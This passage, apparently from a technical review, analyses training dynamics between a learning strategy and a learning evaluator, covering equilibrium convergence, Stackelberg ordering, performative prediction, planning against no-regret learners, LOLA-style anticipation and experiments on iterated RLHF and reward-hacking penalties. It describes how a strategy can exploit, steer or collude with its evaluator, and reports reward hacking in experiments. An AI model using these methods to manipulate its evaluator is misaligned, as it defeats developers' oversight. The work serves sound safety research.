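A developer who releases the last iterate may need more than a guarantee about the average strategy. One solution is to make the last iterate equal the average. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (Tsuchiya, 2025) describes a method by Cai and co-authors in which each side runs optimistic Hedge in the background and plays the running average of its output. Since payoffs are linear, each side can subtract successive totals to recover the feedback that the background strategies would have produced. When the two sides have m and n actions, the strategies played at step t are within order log(mn)/t of equilibrium, and dynamic regret grows only like log T. Tsuchiya slightly improves these bounds and proves that this approach can't achieve a better order of dynamic regret.

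This is much faster than the T^(−1/4) limit described earlier, but that limit applies to players who see only the payoff of the action they took. Here each side sees the expected payoff of all its actions. Averaging is also harder for neural networks than for a table of probabilities, because averaging two networks' parameters doesn't generally average their behaviour. A developer could instead keep old versions of the network and pick one at random for each response.

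These successes all depend on the game being zero-sum. A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's updates don't depend on the other players' payoff functions. Ordinary training is uncoupled because the strategy's gradient contains no term for the evaluator's objective. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no uncoupled rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. The result still allows rules that work for some classes of games, but Duvocelle and colleagues cite it as ruling out a general link between low regret and equilibrium. Tsuchiya points out that being uncoupled is no restriction in a two-player zero-sum game, because a player that knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's, which are the same with the sign reversed.

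The restriction starts to matter when the evaluator's payoffs are only partly opposed to the strategy's, for example because its developer also rewards it for agreeing with users. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023) describe a second, computational obstacle for such games in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*. Low dynamic regret for both players would require play to be close to a Nash equilibrium at some step, and finding even a rough equilibrium of a general two-player game appears to take more than polynomial time. They conclude that for any polynomial-time method there are games in which the players' combined dynamic regret grows in proportion to the number of steps. The result holds for two players and a fixed game, but assumes a standard conjecture about how hard equilibria are to compute.

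### When the payoffs change as well

A developer may also revise the penalties, or what counts as honest work, while both sides are learning. The outcome then depends heavily on whether the game itself pulls play towards equilibrium. Duvocelle and colleagues call a game strictly monotone if, for any two different positions z and z′ and the players' combined payoff gradient v,

$$\langle v(z')-v(z),\; z'-z\rangle < 0$$

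If a changing game settles to a strictly monotone one, play provably converges with probability 1 to that game's equilibrium, even with noisy gradients. Steps that shrink like 1/t are enough when the noise has bounded variance and the game settles at any polynomial rate. Matching pennies narrowly fails to be strictly monotone. Its gradient is v = (−y, x), so the inner product of the change in gradient and the change in strategies is −ΔxΔy + ΔxΔy, which is always zero. Strict monotonicity requires it to be nonzero between any two distinct points.

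A small penalty for moving away from a reference point fixes this. Pulling both sides towards the midpoint with strength 0.1 makes the game strongly monotone, meaning the product is at most a negative constant times the squared distance between the two positions. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games*, derive the range of step sizes for which plain gradient steps contract in games of this kind. In this example, the upper limit is about 0.198. If the reference point isn't the equilibrium, as with a KL penalty towards the starting strategy, play settles somewhere between the reference point and the equilibrium.

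Strong monotonicity lets players follow a moving equilibrium. When the equilibrium's total movement over T steps grows like T^r, Duvocelle and colleagues bound the players' average squared distance from it by order T^(−(1−r)/3). At r = 0.5, halving that bound takes 64 times as many steps. Liu, Yan and colleagues prove that the final strategy also converges to the current equilibrium if the movement per step shrinks to zero. They warn against using regret to measure how well players track the equilibrium. In one of their examples, the equilibrium for one side jumps from 1 to −1 halfway through the run, and a method that weights all past steps equally ends at 0, although its regret grows only like log T. Their alternative measure discounts old errors exponentially, so it can be small only if recent play was close to equilibrium.

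For zero-sum games without this extra structure, Anagnostides and colleagues analyse optimistic gradient steps. Let the gap at step t be the most that either side could gain by changing alone. They prove that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{gap}_t^2 = O(1 + V_{\text{eq}} + V_{\text{pay}})$$

V_pay adds up the squared changes in the payoff table, and V_eq measures how far approximate equilibria have to move. If both grow more slowly than T, the share of steps with a gap above any fixed size goes to zero. V_eq uses approximate equilibria because exact ones can jump after a tiny change in payoffs. In the running example, if the payoff for honest work falls from 0.01 to −0.01, the strategy's equilibrium changes from all honest work to an even mix of A and B. Honest work remains an approximate equilibrium strategy throughout, so V_eq barely increases.

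The guarantee no longer holds when payoffs keep jumping, and optimistic and extragradient methods can then behave differently. Suppose exploits earn 1 or −1 on odd-numbered steps and nothing on even-numbered ones. On an odd step, the previous gradient was zero, so the optimistic rule takes a double step. On the next step, the current gradient is zero and the rule subtracts the old one. Together these equal one ordinary gradient step, so play spirals outwards, reaching 1.28 times the starting distance after 100 steps at s = 0.1. Extragradient computes both of its gradients under the same payoffs, so each odd step still contracts, and the distance shrinks to 0.78 times its starting value. Anagnostides and colleagues credit Feng and co-authors with proving a separation between the two methods in 2023, for changing games with unbounded strategies. To keep extragradient's advantage, a developer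 would have to hold the payoffs fixed between the trial step and the real one.

*Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) studies games whose payoffs change on a repeating schedule. In these games, even average play can fail to approach equilibrium. For example, the stakes in continuous-time matching pennies might triple during the second half of each cycle. This speeds up play but doesn't change its circular path, so play still returns to its starting point. But it spends three times as long in the first half of the cycle, when the evaluator watches A more, as in the second. If the evaluator's probability of watching A swings between 10% and 90%, it averages about 63%, although the equilibrium is always 50%. Regret weights each moment by its stakes, so both sides' regret can vanish while the unweighted average stays away from equilibrium.

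The problem can't be detected from the strategy's score, because the score averages zero over each turn, as it would at equilibrium. *Online Min-Max Optimization* (Vyas and Bullins, 2026) presents a similar case, in which the players' total score stays within a constant of the sum of the equilibrium scores while their average play remains a fixed distance from the equilibrium of the combined game.

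### Exploiting without settling

A strategy that keeps changing can exploit a cycling evaluator, just as it can exploit a slow schedule. With steady stakes and q swinging between 0.1 and 0.9, the evaluator spends about a quarter of each cycle inside the safe interval from 0.35 to 0.65. The rest of the time, the best reply is an exploit. If the evaluator kept to this cycle, a strategy that always switched to the less-watched exploit would earn 0.51 on average, compared with 0.3 for honest work, and would never settle on either exploit.

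This is consistent with the time-average theorem because such an evaluator has high regret, meaning it would have done better with a constant even split. Whether a strategy can stay ahead of an evaluator that reacts to it depends on how quickly each adapts.

### When honest work removes the signal

An evaluator that learns from the strategy's behaviour has the opposite problem, because it loses its learning signal when it succeeds. Under replicator dynamics, its log-odds of watching A rather than B change at a rate of 2(a − b), where a and b are the shares of A and B in the strategy's behaviour. Once the strategy does only honest work, both shares are zero and the evaluator's payoff is −0.3 whatever it watches, so learning neither keeps it in the safe interval nor moves it out.

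Other influences can then move the evaluator. If it trains with REINFORCE and no baseline, the constant score of −0.3 still produces updates. These average zero but vary with the sampled action, so the evaluator's log-odds follow a random walk. The safe interval extends 0.62 in log-odds on either side of its centre, and a walk that starts at the centre with random steps of 0.05 takes about 150 steps on average to reach an edge. Subtracting the group's average score removes this noise, but training on other tasks can still shift the evaluator if those tasks share its parameters.

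If the evaluator drifts to watching A 30% of the time, A earns 0.4 and its log-odds against honest work grow by 0.1 per unit of time. At first the evaluator has few examples of A to learn from. If A makes up 0.1% of responses, a batch of 256 has only a 23% chance of containing at least one. The evaluator corrects itself reliably only after A has become more common. A strategy that has kept some probability on its old exploits, for example because of a KL penalty, will return to them sooner.

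Exploits persist at equilibrium if the evaluator incurs a penalty for watching. Suppose the evaluator can also watch nothing, and its payoff falls by a small amount c whenever it watches either exploit. If the strategy were always honest, the evaluator would watch nothing, and both exploits would then earn 1, so full honesty is no longer an equilibrium. Catching A instead of missing it raises the evaluator's payoff by 2, so watching A breaks even when 2a = c, where a is the probability that the strategy uses A. The same holds for B. At equilibrium, the strategy therefore uses each exploit with probability c/2, and the evaluator watches each with probability 0.35 and nothing with probability 0.3. If c is 0.02, 2% of responses are exploits.

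The cost also brings back the cycling. It depends only on the evaluator's action, so adding the same amount to the strategy's payoff would make the game zero-sum without changing what either side learns. All six actions now have positive probability at equilibrium, which is the condition for recurrence in Mertikopoulos and colleagues' theorem. In continuous time, the share of exploits averages c over the long run, but almost every run keeps returning close to its starting point.

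Adding known exploits to the evaluator's training data may not restore the signal, depending on the mix. With equal numbers of A and B and the linear payoffs of this example, watching A more gains exactly as much on one exploit as it loses on the other, so training does not move the evaluator back towards the middle, wherever it has drifted. A penalty for uneven watching would move it back, which helps only if the midpoint is safe. Alternatively, the developer could train a separate attacker that may use only A and B and always moves towards the one with the higher current payoff. The evaluator would then keep getting a signal no matter how honest the main strategy becomes. But the attacker and the evaluator would be playing matching pennies, so the developer would need a training method that keeps their swings small enough for q to stay between 0.35 and 0.65.

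## Which side adapts faster, and which side anticipates

The cycling between evaluator and strategy came from assuming that both adapt at the same speed and that neither looks ahead. If one side adapts faster, that alone can make training settle. Looking ahead can help or hurt, because a strategy that anticipates an evaluator's updates can also exploit them.

### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to an action, and the other, the follower, sees it and makes its best reply. The leader anticipates that reply when choosing, and its payoff from the best commitment is called the Stackelberg value.

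Suppose the evaluator in the running example must pick one exploit and always watch that one. If the evaluator moves first and watches A, the strategy uses B and scores 1. If the strategy moves first, the evaluator catches whichever exploit it commits to, so the strategy does best by committing to honest work, which scores 0.3. The evaluator therefore prefers to move second. In a zero-sum game, moving second is never worse than moving first, and the two are equally good when a Nash equilibrium exists. This game has one if the evaluator may randomise, and then the order doesn't matter.

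A difference in speed can create an order of moves in training, even though there is no formal one. If one side adapts much faster, it reaches its best reply before the other has moved far, so the slower side is in effect the leader.

### Gradient steps at two speeds

Much of this theory comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces fake data and a discriminator learns to tell it from real data. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) gives the two networks separate learning rates and proves convergence to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can do better by slightly changing its own parameters. The proof assumes that the discriminator has a stable point for each generator, that this point moves smoothly as the generator changes, and that the generator then has a stable point too.

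Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) dropped these assumptions in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* and asked where training can end up. One player changes x to lower f(x, y), and the other changes y to raise it, taking steps k times as large. They defined a local minimax point, which is roughly a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the x player leads and both players can make only small changes. The stable end points of training can differ from the local minimax points at any fixed k, but as k grows without limit the two sets become the same, except in degenerate cases where f has no curvature in some direction of y.

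One of their functions shows the effect of speed:

$$f(x,y) = -x^2 + 5xy - y^2$$

If y stays at 0, x can lower f by moving away from 0 in either direction, so the origin isn't a Nash equilibrium. But if y responds to x's move, its best choice is 2.5x, which makes f equal to 5.25x², so x does best to stay at 0. For very small steps, the origin is stable exactly when k is above 1, meaning y is the faster side. At equal speeds x and y circle the origin, and if x is faster they spiral away from it.

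Matching pennies, where f = xy, is one of the degenerate cases. A faster evaluator slows the outward spiral of plain gradient steps but doesn't reverse it. It helps, though, that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. In continuous time, if the evaluator follows its gradient 100 times as fast as the strategy and stops at those limits, it swings between always watching A and always watching B, while the strategy's use of A eventually stays between 45% and 55%.

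Both sides in these results follow ordinary gradients. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, let the leader account for the follower's reply r(x) as well. If f₁ is the leader's cost, its gradient becomes

$$\frac{df_1}{dx} = \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial y}\,\frac{dr}{dx}$$

In a zero-sum game, the second term is zero once the follower has reached its best reply, because a small change in y no longer affects either side's loss. A slow leader can therefore ignore this term and still move in the right direction. In other games the term generally isn't zero, and a leader that ignores it can miss the Stackelberg equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games the only stable points of their method are local Stackelberg equilibria. In GAN experiments, adding the term to the leader's update removed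 the cycling.

### When the data respond to the evaluator

A developer usually retrains an evaluator by fitting a new version to recent behaviour, which ignores how behaviour will respond to the new version. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study when repeated retraining of this kind converges. In their example, a bank charges a high interest rate to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces data from a distribution D(θ), and the next model minimises the average loss on those data. A model is performatively stable if refitting it to the data it produces returns the same model.

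The result depends on three constants:

- ε, the sensitivity: how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the model
- β, the smoothness: how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the model or the data change
- γ, the strong convexity: the least curvature of the loss

A unit of change in the model moves the data by at most ε, which changes the gradient by at most εβ. The curvature then limits how far the best model moves to at most εβ/γ. So each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most that factor:

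$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_{\text{stable}}\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta_t-\theta_{\text{stable}}\|$$

With β = 2 and γ = 1, a sensitivity of 0.3 gives a factor of 0.6, so at most about 0.6% of the original gap remains after ten rounds. A sensitivity of 0.6 gives a factor of 1.2, so convergence is no longer guaranteed. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions fails.

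An evaluator in matching pennies fails the curvature condition because its payoff, xy, is linear in y. Suppose the strategy responds only slightly to the evaluator, with x = −0.01y. If the evaluator starts at y = 1, always watching A, the strategy plays B slightly more often than A. Refitting then moves the evaluator all the way to y = −1, and the next refit moves it back. With a penalty of cy²/2 for uneven watching, refitting gives y = x/c, so each round multiplies y by −0.01/c and the swings die out if c is above 0.01. Perdomo and colleagues recommend the same kind of penalty for losses that lack curvature.

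Responses that jump can keep retraining from settling even when the loss is well behaved. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) says such jumps are common in practice because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. A strategy that always switches to the exploit with the highest reward also jumps.

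A neural network's loss isn't strongly convex in the network's parameters either. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats that the guarantee needs all three conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) drops convexity in the parameters but requires a stricter sensitivity condition.

A stable model needn't be the best one to deploy. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + m on some days and 0.5 − m on others, and a forecaster who knows which kind of day it is predicts 0.5 + θ or 0.5 − θ. The forecast influences the coin, so that m = 0.2 + 0.2θ. Retraining from θ = 0 gives θ = 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, converging to 0.25, where the forecast is accurate. A forecast of θ = 1/3 exaggerates the bias, which is then only 0.27, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes the coin more predictable. θ = 1/3 is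 the Stackelberg solution with the forecaster as leader. By the same logic, an evaluator selected for how accurate it is once the strategy has adapted could steer the strategy towards behaviour that is easy to score. When the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, the stable and Stackelberg solutions are at most 2Lε/γ apart.

### How often to retrain

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the data respond to a new model at once. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) let people adapt gradually and the decision-maker choose how often to update. In their example, if a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write emails that get past it. If the operator retrains it every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, an email's success depends mostly on the filter that will exist after retraining. Zrnic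 and colleagues prove, under regularity conditions and with a large enough gap in speed, that a slow decision-maker can reach the equilibrium in which it leads, while a fast one's average losses approach those of the equilibrium in which the people lead.

Leading can help both the agents and the decision-maker. In one of their models, a linear regression predicts an outcome from people's features, and people can shift their features by up to B to raise their prediction. If everyone shifts by m in the most profitable direction, refitting shrinks the regression's weight on that direction in proportion to 1/(1 + m²), so the gain from shifting is proportional to m/(1 + m²). This is largest at m = 1. With B = 2 and a true weight of 1:

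| | People shift by | Gain in prediction | Extra prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker leads | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| People lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When people lead, they hold back because they expect the regression to discount whatever they do. When the decision-maker leads, the weight is already fixed, so people use their whole budget. If B is 1 or less, the order makes no difference. Zrnic and colleagues found similar gaps in simulated logistic regressions: in some settings both sides did better when people led, and in others the order made no difference.

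For a developer, the best retraining frequency depends on how far the evaluator moves at each update. Let a, b and h be the shares of exploit A, exploit B and honest work in the strategy's behaviour. If the evaluator fully refits before the strategy has moved much, it always watches the more common exploit, and the strategy's score is

$$0.3h - |a-b|$$

The highest possible score is 0.3, which comes from honest work alone. Because the game is zero-sum, plain gradient steps are enough to move towards it. They reduce whichever exploit is more common until A and B are about equally frequent, and honest work then scores higher than either. Jin and colleagues prove that gradient steps converge against an opponent that finds its best reply each time, although for general functions the end point may be only approximately stationary.

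If the developer instead waits for the strategy to settle between updates, a full refit is the worst choice. The evaluator watches A, the strategy settles on B, the evaluator switches to B, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Small updates avoid this. Suppose the evaluator watches A 10% of the time and raises that by 5 percentage points whenever the strategy has settled on A. After five updates it reaches 35%, where honest work ties with A, and a sixth makes honest work strictly best. Any step smaller than 30 percentage points, the width of the safe interval, will land inside it. However, the strategy exploits the evaluator throughout those five rounds, and each can last a long time if the strategy is slow to leave an action it has settled on.

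This works because the evaluator has information about which direction to move in. The slow decision-maker in Zrnic and colleagues' theorem has less information. It tries a small random change, waits for people to adapt, measures its loss and adjusts. The bound on its average excess loss shrinks like T^(−1/4) over T updates, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many updates. For a fast evaluator, the theorem assumes that people learn which actions do best once the evaluator has responded to them. Gradient training isn't designed to do that, so outside zero-sum games a fast evaluator may face a model that never learns to hold back.

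A fast follower is also easy to manipulate when the leader understands it. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-sharing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back on.

### Planning against a learner

Many learning rules are so predictable that an opponent can plan around them. A rule is mean-based if it almost never picks an action whose total payoff so far is clearly behind the best total. More precisely, if an action trails by more than δT in a game of T rounds, the rule picks it with probability at most δ, where δ shrinks to zero as T grows. Hedge and several other standard no-regret methods are mean-based.

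Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, show what this costs a buyer. In each round a seller offers one item, which is worth 1/4 to the buyer half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The best fixed price earns 1/4 per round on average. Suppose the seller gives the item away for the first half of the game and then charges 1. For each of the three values, the buyer keeps a separate total for the action "buy":

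- at a value of 1/4, the total grows by 1/4 per relevant round while the item is free and then falls by 3/4, so the buyer stops buying two thirds of the way through the game
- at a value of 1/2, it grows and then falls by 1/2, so the buyer keeps paying twice what the item is worth until the end
- at a value of 1, it never falls

The seller earns T/6 while the buyer still buys at every value, and another T/6 in the last third, when the buyer buys half the time. The total of T/3 beats the T/4 from the best fixed price. With more options, a seller can take nearly everything the item is worth to the buyer, or about T/2 here. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends this result to several buyers and finds that it holds whichever mean-based rules they use.

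Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) studied the question in general games in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. Each cell below gives the planner's payoff, then the learner's. Where the table has 0.1, the paper has a quantity that shrinks as the game gets longer.

| | Learner: Left | Learner: Middle | Learner: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Planner: Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

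The planner's preferred outcome is Bottom against Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the planner loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever the learner replies, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

Now suppose the planner plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for 500. The learner's totals, for what each action would have earned, are:

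| After round | Left | Middle | Right | What the learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | The game is over |

From round 551 on, the planner earns 2 per round, for a total of about 900. The learner could have stopped this by playing Middle, but it avoids Middle because the planner made that move score badly throughout the first half of the game. If the learner is an evaluator, Middle could be a strict setting that looked useless while the strategy behaved in a way that made the setting misfire.

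The learner earned 0 in total, and no fixed action would have earned more, so ordinary regret doesn't reveal the problem. Swap regret does, because it measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Replacing Right with Middle would have gained 450.

Deng and colleagues prove that a planner can't average more than the Stackelberg value against a learner whose swap regret per round goes to zero. In the rounds when such a learner plays a given action, that action must be close to a best reply to the planner's average behaviour in those rounds. The planner therefore does no better in those rounds than if it had openly committed to that average. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that for any learner without low swap regret, there is a game in which a planner can gain more than the Stackelberg value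 by an amount proportional to the number of rounds.

According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), a planner facing a learner with no swap regret cannot do better in the long run than by playing its Stackelberg strategy every round, so it gains nothing from deceptive timing. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that the planner's advantage may disappear very slowly, and that games with private information or several moves per round need stronger conditions. Language model evaluation may well be such a game, since a strategy can vary by prompt.

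An ordinary no-regret guarantee is enough when the game is constant-sum or the learner has only two actions. The running example meets both conditions, so a strategy that plans against a no-regret evaluator earns at most 0.3 per step plus the evaluator's regret per step. An evaluator that always watches the most recently used exploit doesn't have low regret, and a strategy that alternates between A and B earns 1 at every step against it.

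Even an evaluator with no swap regret gives the planner its Stackelberg value, which can exceed the planner's payoff at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose again that the evaluator incurs a penalty of 0.02 for watching and may also watch nothing. If the planner uses each exploit in just under 1% of responses, the evaluator does slightly better by not watching. The planner then earns about 0.314 per response, compared with 0.3 at equilibrium.

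### Anticipating the next gradient step

A gradient learner can anticipate its opponent without planning a whole game. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a method, known as LOLA, in which a player computes how its own parameters will affect the opponent's next gradient step. If the opponent's step size is η, player 1 raises

$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big)$$

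where V₁ and V₂ are the players' expected payoffs. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) writes the resulting update as an ordinary gradient step plus the term

$$s\,\eta\,\big[\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big]^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

with s as player 1's own step size. The first factor measures how much player 1 cares about a change in the opponent, and the second how much player 1 can influence the opponent's step.

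In matching pennies the strategy's payoff is −xy and the evaluator's is xy, so the first factor is −x, the second is 1, and the extra term is −sηx. The extra term pulls the strategy towards an even split. If both sides use the method with η = s, their steps are identical to the extragradient steps that spiral inwards. If only the strategy does, play circles the even split without spiralling inwards or outwards. This fits the original experiments on a repeated version of matching pennies, where ordinary learners failed to converge but pairs of LOLA learners reached the equilibrium.

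Anticipation can also lead learners to cooperate, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Ordinary gradient learners ended up defecting, whereas pairs of LOLA learners mostly learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The same ability could help a strategy and an evaluator collude if their interests partly agree.

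LOLA looks only one step ahead, as *LOQA* (2024) notes, and it assumes that the opponent is an ordinary gradient learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because two LOLA players each expect to steer the other without being steered, and they can move away from points where ordinary learners would have settled. The basic method also needs the opponent's parameters. When these are hidden, a player can estimate them from the opponent's behaviour, which *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) attributes to the original work.

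### A fixed update rule is a fixed target

An evaluator that learns by a fixed rule is a moving target only for a strategy that ignores the rule. The evaluator's current state and its update rule together form a larger environment that doesn't change. A strategy trained on its total score over many of the evaluator's updates therefore faces a stationary problem, and it can settle on an exploit of the update rule just as it would settle on a flaw in a fixed evaluator. Drawing the rule at random from a pool has the same strengths and weaknesses as drawing the evaluator at random.

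A planner needs little information to exploit a mean-based evaluator. Deng and colleagues show that it needs the learner's payoffs, from which it can calculate the totals in advance. It doesn't need to know which mean-based rule it faces or watch what the learner does. For a learner with N actions, only the N − 1 differences between totals matter, and the planner must steer them through the regions where the learner plays what the planner wants. How to compute the best path in general is an open question.

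The planner needs a long horizon. In the example above, it earns nothing for 550 rounds. If it looked only 20 rounds ahead, it might play Top for 10 rounds and Bottom for 10, gaining about 18 instead of 900. The seller in the auction also gives up half a game's revenue before it earns anything.

Ordinary training of language models on single responses does not reward steering the evaluator's future updates, since each step depends only on the current evaluator's scores. Rewarding it would require training across updates, for example by counting scores from before and after an update towards the same total. A developer can also reward it unintentionally by comparing whole training runs on their final proxy score and keeping the best settings, since those settings may have scored well by steering the evaluator's updates. Scoring the finished runs with a separate evaluator that none of them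 could influence removes that incentive.

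## Experiments in which the evaluator is retrained

In the running example, updating the evaluator means changing one number, the probability of watching A. Real evaluators are usually neural networks, which developers update by training them on new examples, often ones the strategy has just produced. Researchers have retrained evaluators before, during and between training runs. In Go, they have also repeated the retraining for nine rounds.

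### Retraining between runs

Reward models are least reliable on the unusual responses that optimisation produces. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the obvious repair, which is to collect new preferences on those responses and start again. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Each of their four rounds had three steps:

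1. The current strategy writes two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a labeller picks the better one.
2. A new reward model trains on the labels.
3. The strategy trains for 6,000 steps against the new reward model.

The labeller was a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, whose score also served as the true score. The strategy had 410 million parameters and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million, which is very small by current standards. Wolf and colleagues ran eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four.

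In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the strategy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, strategies that restarted from the original model each time kept a positive gold score even at large divergences.

The size of the improvement depended on what the developer kept from earlier rounds. Training the reward model on the pooled preferences from every round worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Training it on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, or on 1,000 sampled evenly from all rounds, also beat the first round, but by less. The first round had no fewer comparisons than the latest 1,000, so the later set's advantage must come from covering the responses of an already optimised strategy. The even sample covers the same rounds as the full pool, so the pool's advantage over it comes from having more data.

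Keeping old reward models was less useful than keeping old data. Wolf and colleagues tried combining the reward models by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their parameters. With 70-million-parameter models, none of these methods clearly beat using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, using the average or lowest score had, by the fourth round, come close to the results of pooling the data.

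The starting point for each round mattered even more. When the strategy continued from the previous round, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Strategies that restarted from the original model, with preferences sampled the same way, improved every round. Starting each round partway between the old and new parameters gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

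Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the strategy had concentrated its probability on a few responses. A better evaluator has little effect on a strategy that no longer samples better responses. Restarting avoids this but discards any real improvement from the last round.

Gains flattened after three rounds, and slight overoptimisation remained in every configuration. Repeated retraining may not converge. The convergence guarantee for performative prediction requires that a small change in the evaluator cause only a small change in the data, but Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in a reward model can produce a very different strategy.

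Baldo and colleagues had less success with retraining. They had a list of 20 habits that strategies had used to exploit their clinical reward model, and built about 15,000 new comparisons to correct them. Each paired a response with none of these habits with a response to the same prompt that had at least one. They retrained the reward model on the new comparisons and the original 30,000, then trained a strategy against it. The strategy's score on an outside benchmark rose and then fell while its reward kept rising, and most of the exploits were new.

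The two results may differ because the studies used different amounts of retraining and different kinds of new data. Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, whereas Wolf and colleagues were still seeing improvement in the third round. Wolf and colleagues used a gold model to compare ordinary responses, which can correct any flaw the gold model can detect, including flaws nobody has described. Baldo and colleagues' clinical comparisons targeted a list of flaws, and each preferred response had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. A response with an unlisted exploit could easily meet that requirement, so some of the new comparisons may have taught the retrained model to keep rewarding the exploit.

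### Correcting the evaluator during a run

The penalties that Baldo and colleagues added during training worked better. As described earlier, one language model keeps looking for new exploits and another deducts points for them. Each run lasted 200 steps and trained a model with 35 billion parameters. The clinical benchmark runs from 1 to 6 and the story benchmark from 0 to 100:

| Task and reward | Peak benchmark score | Average benchmark score, steps 150–200 | Average reward model score, steps 150–200 |
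|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

With penalties, the strategy earned a lower proxy score but did better work, though there was still a small decline after the peak. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged both benchmarks, which could have favoured the method, but two other judges ranked the counselling runs in the same order, with gaps at least as large. The counselling comparison used only one run of each kind, so some of the difference could be luck.

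Timing probably explains much of the contrast with the retrained reward model. That model stayed fixed throughout the next run, so training had 200 steps to find its remaining flaws. New penalties, however, kept arriving during training. In the counselling run, the first came at step 5 and the twentieth at step 187.

The penalties also act more directly. Suppose the reward model adds g to the score of any response with a certain habit, and the judge catches the habit with probability d. Each active penalty subtracts 0.5, so the habit changes the expected reward by

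$$g - 0.5\,d$$

and stops paying once g falls below 0.5d. Baldo and colleagues don't divide rewards by the group's spread, so the whole deduction reaches the gradient. Retraining gives no such assurance. A reward model can learn to rank most of the new pairs correctly and still add something for the habit elsewhere, and the accuracy of this one hardly changed (78.61%, up from 78.48%).

Baldo and colleagues don't report a run with all 20 penalties in place from the first step, which would separate the effect of timing from that of the direct deduction. They did apply evolving penalties on top of the retrained reward model, and the strategy again ended with a higher benchmark score than without them.

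The method can't stop an exploit before it appears. Until a penalty covered it, the habit of opening replies with "Okay" spread as quickly as it did without penalties. Training on longer conversations, in which the reward model could see earlier replies, didn't prevent hacking either. Without penalties, the benchmark score still rose and fell, and many of the same habits appeared.

A discriminator can react without anyone having to put the exploit into words. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a model to accompany a live melody, choosing each chord before it hears the note that the chord will accompany. Their main reward measured how well the chords fitted the melody, and the strategy exploited it by repeating a few safe chords. They therefore added a discriminator that learned, during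 the run, to tell the strategy's chord sequences from those in real songs. If the discriminator gives a sequence a probability D of being real, the strategy earns an extra

$$-\log(1-D)$$

Repetitive sequences are easy to recognise, so they earn little from this term.

Wu and colleagues describe two sources of instability. Every update to the discriminator changes the reward that the strategy is learning to maximise. And if the discriminator learns too fast, it scores everything the strategy produces as almost certainly fake. A sequence with a discriminator output of D = 0.02 then receives only 0.01 more reward than one with D = 0.01, whereas the difference between D = 0.6 and D = 0.7 is 0.29. The other rewards easily outweigh a difference as small as 0.01.

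Their update schedule has two phases:

- for the first 200 updates of the strategy, the discriminator updates once for every five
- after that, it updates only when the average of the extra reward over the last three strategy updates is above 1

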